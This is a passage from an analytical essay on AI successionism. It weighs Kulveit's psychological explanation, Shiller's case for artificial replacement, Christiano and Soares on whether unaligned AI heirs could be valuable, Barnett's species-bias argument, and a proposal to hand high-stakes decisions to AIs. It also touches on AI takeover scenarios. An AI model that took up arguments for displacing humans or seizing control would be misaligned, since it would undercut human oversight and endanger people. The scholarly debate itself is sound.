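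In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports overhearing people in San Francisco say that everyone could disappear if something better took our place, but she writes that successionism "doesn't seem like a popular or common position". She far more often met people who expect humanity to survive under the rule of a benevolent AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites her estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handing over control in this way. These supporters are at most control successionists, and adding them to Critch's figures would confuse two different beliefs.

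No known survey has asked AI researchers whether the replacement of humanity would be acceptable. The closest is a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers that asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them gave a probability, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. These estimates don't show whether the researchers would welcome or oppose such an outcome.

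Any survey would also have to overcome people's reluctance to answer honestly. AI Frontiers reports that Michael Druggan, an xAI employee, posted accelerationist opinions on X and soon afterwards announced that he no longer worked at xAI because of posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". Colleagues who agree with him have good reason not to disclose their views.

### Objections and Kulveit's replies

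Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, commented under the essay that one could write a very similar post about AI safety. People who warn about AI can also see themselves as heroes, and another commenter mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that part of the appeal is feeling that one knows a hugely important secret. Ngo also thought it bad form to speculate about opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. He would have preferred three separate posts: a neutral one on how ideologies spread, a rebuttal of successionism, and then an account of why people believe it.

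Kulveit largely accepted this. He replied that he has overlapping concerns about the "doom memeplex", his name for the cluster of ideas around AI catastrophe, and that he should have used several examples. He defended using a case study because readers of an abstract account don't see the point. He also said that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it "almost no matter what the ideology is". This hurts his own case, because if the explanation weakens true and false ideologies alike, the fact that a reader feels less drawn to successionism after reading the essay doesn't show that it is false.

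Another commenter doubted that relief from tension is the main reason people adopt successionism. The commenter argued that many people arrive at it by thinking about value, consciousness and the far future, and that if we explain away their conclusions, we could do the same to almost any belief. The commenter appealed to reliabilism, the position in epistemology that a belief should be judged by whether a reliable process produced it. Kulveit answered that he doesn't claim most ideas spread by relieving dissonance. People obey red lights, for example, because doing so is useful. Successionism interests him because he thinks it isn't useful in that way, and its ingredients are too weak or too unattractive to explain its spread by themselves. He also thinks questions about value and the far future are so hard that a clever person can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly anything, and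 will tend to find reasons for what they already believe.

He may well be right about the difficulty, but it affects both sides. If profound-sounding arguments for arbitrary conclusions are easy to find, so are arguments for keeping humanity in charge. His reasoning by elimination also leaves out some possible explanations, including status. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, while a start-up can gain attention by promising to replace all human labour. A young engineer who isn't worried might still adopt a shocking view to impress friends.

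Kulveit also argued that close to zero philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he mentions, and that competent ones see clear mistakes in them. He is about right on the number, but there is at least one important exception to the broader claim that philosophers reject replacement. Derek Shiller argued in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (*Bioethics*, 2017) that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if we would sacrifice comparatively little to do so. He added that we may soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits we choose, including the capacity for better lives than ours. He concluded that we should then engineer our own extinction, so that the planet's resources can go to them.

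Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça are a less clear case. In "Human Extinction and AI" (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2024), they hold that humanity has intrinsic value and that we should protect it from extinction. They consider AI successors as a way to preserve something of what we care about if extinction becomes unavoidable. Planning for extinction in this way does not imply wanting it, so their position differs from Shiller's.

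Shiller is only one philosopher, so his example doesn't refute Kulveit's claim that very few people reach the view by careful reasoning. But his argument doesn't rely on inevitability, on thermodynamics or on calling machines our children, so Kulveit's criticism of the forms of successionism he quotes doesn't apply to it. Successionism can also follow from total utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. AI Frontiers argues that this theory favours replacement if AIs can be much happier than humans on the same resources. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom accept that total wellbeing could be much greater in a world populated by such minds, although they discuss a compromise in which humans keep a small share. People can reach successionism, or come close to it, from premises they held before chatbots existed.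 Careful reasoning therefore leads some people to the view, even if Kulveit is right that they are few.

A third difficulty is that believers may never have felt the distress. Kulveit says most people working on AI capabilities know the basic arguments for risk, but people can know an argument without fearing its conclusion. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey in which researchers were broadly unconcerned. One respondent dismissed the rogue superintelligence of science fiction and worried instead about people using much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit. A researcher with that view doesn't face the builder's dilemma about extinction. Moravec may not have faced it either, since he was writing about mind children in 1988, when no one was close to building them. Kulveit can reply that his theory concerns how successionism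 spread rather than how it was invented, and that Moravec merely supplied material for later builders who had more to feel guilty about. That reply is fair, but it depends on the later converts being distressed, which nobody has checked.

Builders who do feel the tension often deal with it in other ways. A commenter under Kulveit's essay compared AI with death, which people handle by accepting it as inevitable, by not thinking about it, or by deciding that it gives life meaning. Successionism resembles the third response, but the commenter expected acceptance to be more common. Teslo met a builder at a large AI lab who was resigned in this way. He said that permanent rule by an AI was not his preferred outcome but that superintelligence could no longer be stopped. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon addressed the same attitude when he asked lab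 researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

Other AI developers don't console themselves with successionism. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) recounts an interview in which Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, said that people should be angry at him and everyone else developing AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which acknowledges a real risk of losing control and asks the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Signing was much safer than publicly endorsing extinction, so the number of signatures doesn't indicate how many people are privately successionists, but it does show that AI developers can admit the danger without coming to welcome it.

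### Does the explanation debunk the belief?

Kulveit stops short of arguing that successionism is false because it is comforting. His theory can still support a debunking argument about the people who hold it:

1. Builders of AI who accept successionism do so because it relieves their discomfort about their work.
2. It would relieve that discomfort equally well if it were false.
3. So these builders would accept it whether or not it was true.
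4. If people would accept a claim whether or not it was true, their acceptance is no evidence for it.
5. So the builders' acceptance is no evidence for successionism, and those who have no other grounds for the belief are not justified in holding it.

The second premise is hard to deny, but the first is weak because the evidence for it is anecdotal and people often have more than one reason for what they believe. An engineer might be relieved by Shiller's conclusion and also understand his argument.

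A hypothetical example shows how much the first premise matters. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that successionism is true, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then learns that a certain builder believes it. If builders adopt the view 5% of the time whether or not it is true, the builder's belief is no evidence and the reader should stay at 10%. If they instead adopt it 10% of the time when it is true and 5% of the time when it is false, the odds double to 2 to 9, and the probability rises to 2/11, or about 18%. In this second case, a builder's agreement is some evidence for successionism even if comfort has a large influence on builders.

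If ten such builders had made up their minds independently, their shared belief would double the odds ten times, to 1,024 to 9, a probability above 99%. But people who share an office, a reading list and a source of anxiety have not decided independently, and ten of them may provide little more evidence than one. It is also odd to ask how often people would believe a moral claim "if it were false", since moral truths presumably don't vary from one situation to another. The percentages are best read as a reader's guess at how well builders respond to good reasons.

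Neither calculation refutes an argument for succession, and someone who examines Shiller's premises directly doesn't need to trust a builder's judgement.

Better data could settle whether the first premise is true. If Kulveit is right, successionism should be more common inside AI labs than among computer scientists elsewhere with similar training and philosophical views. But labs may attract people who already hold the view, so researchers would also need to survey new employees before they start and again a year or two later, measuring both their opinions and their distress about AI risk. Kulveit's theory predicts that the employees who were most troubled at the start and stayed in the job would move furthest toward some comforting belief, and that their distress would then fall. If calm employees became successionists just as often, that would be evidence against the theory.

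The questions would have to distinguish AI rule from human extinction and protect people like Druggan. One way to protect them is to give half the employees a list of four harmless opinions, give the other half the same list plus "it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity", and ask everyone only how many they agree with. The difference between the two averages estimates the share who accept replacement, and no one has to admit to it.

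So far, the closest thing to a before-and-after record of people's views comes from a few public figures. Musk argued against Page's view in 2015 and later founded an AI company. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026) notes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took the post to mean that AI should replace our species. Kulveit would predict this change of tone, but Musk didn't say in the post what should happen to humans, and he has had other reasons to change his mind over those eleven years. The commentator David Shapiro, by contrast, wrote in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) that he no longer believes in succession but still finds the arguments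 for it compelling.

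## Would AI heirs carry what matters, and may humans favour themselves?

Even if Kulveit is right that many people accept successionism because it comforts them, AI heirs might still be worth having. Some of the most careful writing on this question comes from people who worry about an AI takeover, and they disagree with one another.

### Would AI heirs be valuable by default?

Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he tells readers who take him for a human chauvinist that he would count a future full of strange artificial minds, having fun in ways he could barely understand, as a win. He fears AI takeover because he expects it to leave a universe with no fun in it.

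According to Soares, the wish to see strange minds flourish is itself a human value. In his parable, travellers from Earth meet the drones of an ant queen, who say they would love to kill the humans and lay eggs in their corpses, but the humans are too strong. The humans ask whether sentient beings naturally respect one another. "No," the drones reply, "that's a you thing." The queen is sentient, so humans may wish her well, but that gives her no reason to wish them well. Concern for all minds is broader than a taste for vanilla ice cream, but an AI won't acquire either unless its makers put it there.

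A second parable concerns complexity, which Schmidhuber and others treat as a sign of progress. In it, an AI fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows, no two alike. It has dismantled itself to free resources for more shows, and nothing conscious is left to watch them. The AI achieved its complex goals, but nobody is better off.

Soares says he is stating his position, not arguing for it, and he doesn't address the empirical question of whether AIs might pick up some concern for others by training on human writing and feedback. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks it plausible that AIs will be at least somewhat "nice", as humans are somewhat nice to animals. One argument for this is that evolution gave people a little concern even for weak strangers who can do nothing for them, and nobody knows whether such concern is harder to produce through training than through genes.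 *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* reviews the exchange and finds it unresolved. But our treatment of animals is a low standard, since we keep factory farms as well as nature reserves. An AI that met it might spare some people and still do nothing worthwhile with the rest of the universe.

Christiano argued in a 2018 essay, "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", that a future run by AIs could be good either because the AIs want what we want or because they want something different that is still worth having. He spends most of his time on the first possibility and regards the second as a plausible plan B.

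He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the universe than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If the aligned future is worth 1 and extinction 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor has to produce at least 90% of the value an aligned AI would. This standard is demanding, and it doesn't account for what happens to the people on Earth.

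Christiano then distinguishes being a moral patient from having aims whose fulfilment would be good, two properties that sympathetic people tend to confuse. An AI can have the first without the second, just as a sadist can suffer and still have aims that nobody should promote. People who rightly object to cruelty toward AIs may therefore come to welcome whatever the AIs decide to do. Companies will also be able to design AIs to attract sympathy. Christiano imagines an AI with the outlook of PepsiCo that seems more human than humans do, so that anyone who objects to giving it the universe looks like a moral monster. He thinks a corporation is as accurate a comparison for AI as a child is, since we create both, and few parents would be consoled to know that an automated PepsiCo was maximizing profits in another galaxy.

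Christiano appeals to the golden rule to argue that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors, which many of his colleagues deny. Suppose that people could simulate the evolution of life on a planet like ours until a civilization appeared, then give that civilization control of the real world. Its members would count as unaligned AI, because they would run on computers and would not be trying to do what we want. If every civilization did this, each would give up its own world and receive another, and all of them would avoid the 10% risk of extinction. Selfish civilizations would accept a world but never give one up, so the simulators would have to test candidates and release only those that would make the trade themselves. Christiano admits that the scheme is "completely insane" as a way to build AI. If any unaligned AIs would be good successors, many probably would be, and his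 best guess was that the most important question in moral philosophy is which ones.

The example supports Soares as much as Christiano. The simulated civilization seems a promising heir because it evolved under pressures like ours and so probably has something like love and curiosity. A program trained to predict text or win contracts has no such history. They differ mainly over how often other processes would produce something as good, and Christiano is very unsure. He guessed that what the AIs themselves want would be good enough to recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align them, and added that more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%. Even if he knew how to make an unaligned AI that was probably good, he would build an aligned one, because people with an aligned AI can take their time and choose a successor later.

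### Is preferring humans a bias?

Matthew Barnett, who has since co-founded a company that aims to automate all human work, argues that the usual utilitarian case for delaying AI rests on a hidden preference for the human species. The usual reasoning is that a catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value while a delay would only postpone it, so even a small reduction in risk justifies a long delay. Barnett accepts this for an asteroid that kills everything, but he argues that an AI takeover is different because civilization would continue under AI control. To justify a long delay, a utilitarian who counts everyone's wellbeing equally must therefore also assume that the AI civilization would be worth less than the human one.

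The value of delaying AI to reduce takeover risk depends on how an AI future compares with a human one. If a human future is worth 1 and an AI future is worth r, a delay that cuts the risk of takeover by one percentage point gains 0.01 × (1 − r). That gain is 0.01 when r is 0, about 0.0075 when r is roughly 0.25, which corresponds to Christiano's guess, and 0.001 when r is 0.9. When r is 1.1, the delay instead loses 0.001, before counting any downsides of the delay itself.

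For someone who cares about the very long run, however, a ten-year delay matters very little. If civilization could last a billion years, the delay loses about one part in a hundred million. Even at r = 0.9, the gain from delay is 100,000 times that loss. Barnett is right that the utilitarian case needs another premise, but that premise need only be that r is slightly less than 1.

Barnett replies that nobody has shown that it does. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* he suggests that low estimates come from the stereotype of an AI that wants only paperclips. Real AIs will learn from human data and may have goals as rich as ours. Doubts about whether AIs would be conscious don't settle the matter either. If AIs have a 70% chance of being conscious and a future of conscious AIs would be worth 1.5 times a human one, then r is 1.05. Since AI civilization might be much better or much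 worse than ours, he recommends suspending judgement.

But r has to be estimated for the AIs that would actually take over. An AI that seizes power from unwilling people has already shown how it treats other minds, and this should lower our estimate of how well it would use the universe. Delay could also raise r, if researchers used the time to study machine consciousness and learn how to build better successors. Someone whose best guess for r is exactly 1 would then still have a reason to wait.

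Barnett has a separate argument on behalf of people now alive. Suppose a ten-year pause cuts the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%, saving an expected 82 million people, about 1% of the world's population. About 68 million people die each year, so if AI medicine could have saved them all, the pause would lead to 680 million preventable deaths. But the conclusion changes if the medicine would have prevented only one in ten of those deaths, because the pause would then lead to 68 million deaths, fewer than the 82 million it is expected to prevent. The comparison also leaves out anyone born later.

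Barnett does not think a takeover would be acceptable, and says it would be a moral disaster for everyone to die even if equally valuable AIs replaced us. Torres's distinction between Going Extinct, the process by which humanity ends, and Being Extinct, the condition afterwards, shows why Barnett can say this consistently. If r is near 1, little value is lost by our being extinct, but killing eight billion people is no less wrong. On the equivalence view, which Torres broadly accepts, extinction is bad only because of the harm done in the process, and that harm is enough to condemn a violent takeover.

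A peaceful succession is a harder case for the equivalence view. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. If the arguments were good and nobody was coerced, an equivalence theorist would have no objection. Perhaps nobody could freely consent to the proposals of a mind that can persuade people of anything. But if the consent were free, an objection would have to rest on something lost afterwards, or on loyalty to our own kind.

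The AI researcher Nina Panickssery defends that loyalty. She grants that it would be hard to justify defining value in a way that requires biological humans, but says her opposition to AI succession doesn't depend on such a definition. She prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She wouldn't have her relatives killed or sterilized so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and she sees no reason to treat humanity differently. This answers Hanson's charge of prejudice even if the machines are kind and wise, the case that Carlsmith's reply left open.

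Panickssery accepts gradual change in which each generation of humanity comes from the last and endorses the next, as happened between our ape ancestors and us. She contrasts this with a history in which chimpanzees breed llamas for meat, the llamas become clever and good, and they peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas might be better than the chimpanzees by every impartial measure, but they would still have replaced the chimpanzees.

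Critics point out that a preference isn't justified just because it is hardwired. One told Panickssery that he also had a biological urge to hurt people who opposed him, and that he worked hard to suppress it. Racists, too, have described their feelings as natural loyalty to kin. Partiality toward family is easier to defend because relatives share a life and depend on one another, whereas nobody has that kind of relationship with humans born 10,000 years from now. Barnett, who makes this argument, is partial to his family, his friends and many other living people, but he thinks that valuing the species above its members is like a nationalist valuing the nation above its residents. He suspects that most people would choose a century of utopia, followed by a painless end and a universe of sentient aliens, over two years of misery followed by a new population of humans. He is probably right,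 but those people may still be willing to make large sacrifices, though not unlimited ones, for humanity's survival.

Two philosophers give Panickssery firmer support. In "The Human Prejudice", Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that our part of the universe would be better without us. He thought a human who agreed to help them would invite the question "Which side are you on?" Williams held that our values have to start from a human point of view because we have no other. Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres quotes, argues that valuing something usually includes wanting it to last. Someone who loves human songs, friendships and jokes therefore has a reason to want them to continue, and a different civilization with equally good songs would not replace them. Unlike racism, neither argument requires treating outsiders as worthless. Both can justify declining to be replaced,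 but not mistreating AIs that turn out to be moral patients.

### Must one choose?

We may not have to choose between humans and AI heirs, because the universe has room for both. In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", Shulman and Bostrom start with "super-beneficiaries", beings that would gain far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. Digital minds could be cheap to run and easy to copy. They could also think faster than humans, and a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would fit eighty years of experience into about a month. Engineers might give such minds pleasures that never fade with repetition. A utilitarian who compared only the benefits would therefore give all the resources to the digital minds.

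Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to the super-beneficiaries, and giving the super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For a total utilitarian, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. They think it may also be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything from an ordinary human perspective, because advanced technology would make even a tiny share enormous.

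The utilitarian figure follows if wellbeing is proportional to resources. How well humans would live on their 0.01% depends on growth. If the economy becomes a million times larger, 0.01% of it is a hundred times present world output. If it grows only a hundredfold, 0.01% is a hundredth of present output and people would starve. The compromise therefore suits a civilization that has spread into space, where 0.01% of the sun's light is more than 100,000 times what reaches the Earth today.

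The case for a bargain is strongest before anyone knows who will win. Suppose each side has an even chance of getting everything and otherwise gets nothing. Each then has an expected value of 0.5 by its own standard. The compromise gives the utilitarians 0.9999 and the humans at least 0.9, so both should accept it.

An agreement between humans and AIs would have to fix humanity's total share of resources. If resources were divided equally per head, a digital mind could gain more by copying itself, and the human share would shrink toward nothing. Voting raises the same problem, since a candidate might win an election by manufacturing supporters. Someone would also have to enforce the agreement after AIs become more powerful than humans, so alignment would still be necessary.

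Alignment may conflict with treating AIs well. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid mistreating them while also preventing unaligned ones from threatening humanity. Confining a person, rewriting their desires and staging deceptive tests of their loyalty would normally be serious wrongs, and safety researchers do all of these things to AI systems. We could avoid the dilemma for now by not creating such AIs until we understand them better.

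The Forethought essay that defended a handover by appeal to value drift asks humans to share power as well as resources. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a personal guest post by a pseudonymous utilitarian blogger, proposes that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. This is control successionism, which does not require anyone to die. The post argues that AIs could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to manage a world that changes too quickly for human deliberation. Humans would hand over control only after strong evidence that the AIs were aligned, good at philosophy, stable in their aims and still willing to change their minds for good reasons. The AIs would also have to do well on smaller tasks first, such as running a company.

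Bentham's Bulldog expects good moral reasoning to make the future far more valuable. He guesses that a future without guidance from any moral theory would have less than 10% of the value of a sensible compromise among theories. If there are moral truths, he guesses that the compromise would have less than 10% of the value of the best future, so the unguided future would have less than 1%. If these guesses are right, a human future is a poor standard of comparison, and reflective AIs could have an r above 100. But they are guesses about the value of worlds that nobody can describe in detail.

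Bentham's Bulldog answers the objection that a handover would disempower humans by arguing that the alternative could disempower far more beings. Nearly all future minds may be digital, and a human government might deny them any say or allow them to suffer on a vast scale. Bentham's Bulldog also doubts that taking part in decisions matters much for its own sake, since voters already delegate most choices to representatives, children cannot vote, and nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer should help choose its treatments. On this view, one person's loss of a vote is surely worth accepting if it benefits billions of others.

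Each of these comparisons has a weakness. Voters can dismiss their representatives, and children grow up. Doctors and patients agree that the aim is to cure the cancer, but people disagree about what the future is for. The billions of disenfranchised digital minds will exist only if someone creates them, so the argument is a reason to be careful about creating them as well as a reason to give them power. The essay suggests surveying philosophers on whether AIs have surpassed the best humans at philosophy, but philosophers who disagree about ethics would probably also disagree about which AI was right.

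Bentham's Bulldog takes the danger of a mistaken handover seriously and would ideally make an early one reversible, through a legal process for humans to take back control. This safeguard conflicts with the essay's preferred route, which is to give digital minds political rights and let them gain power by outnumbering humans. Once AIs held most of the votes, humans could regain control only with the AIs' agreement or by revoking their political rights.
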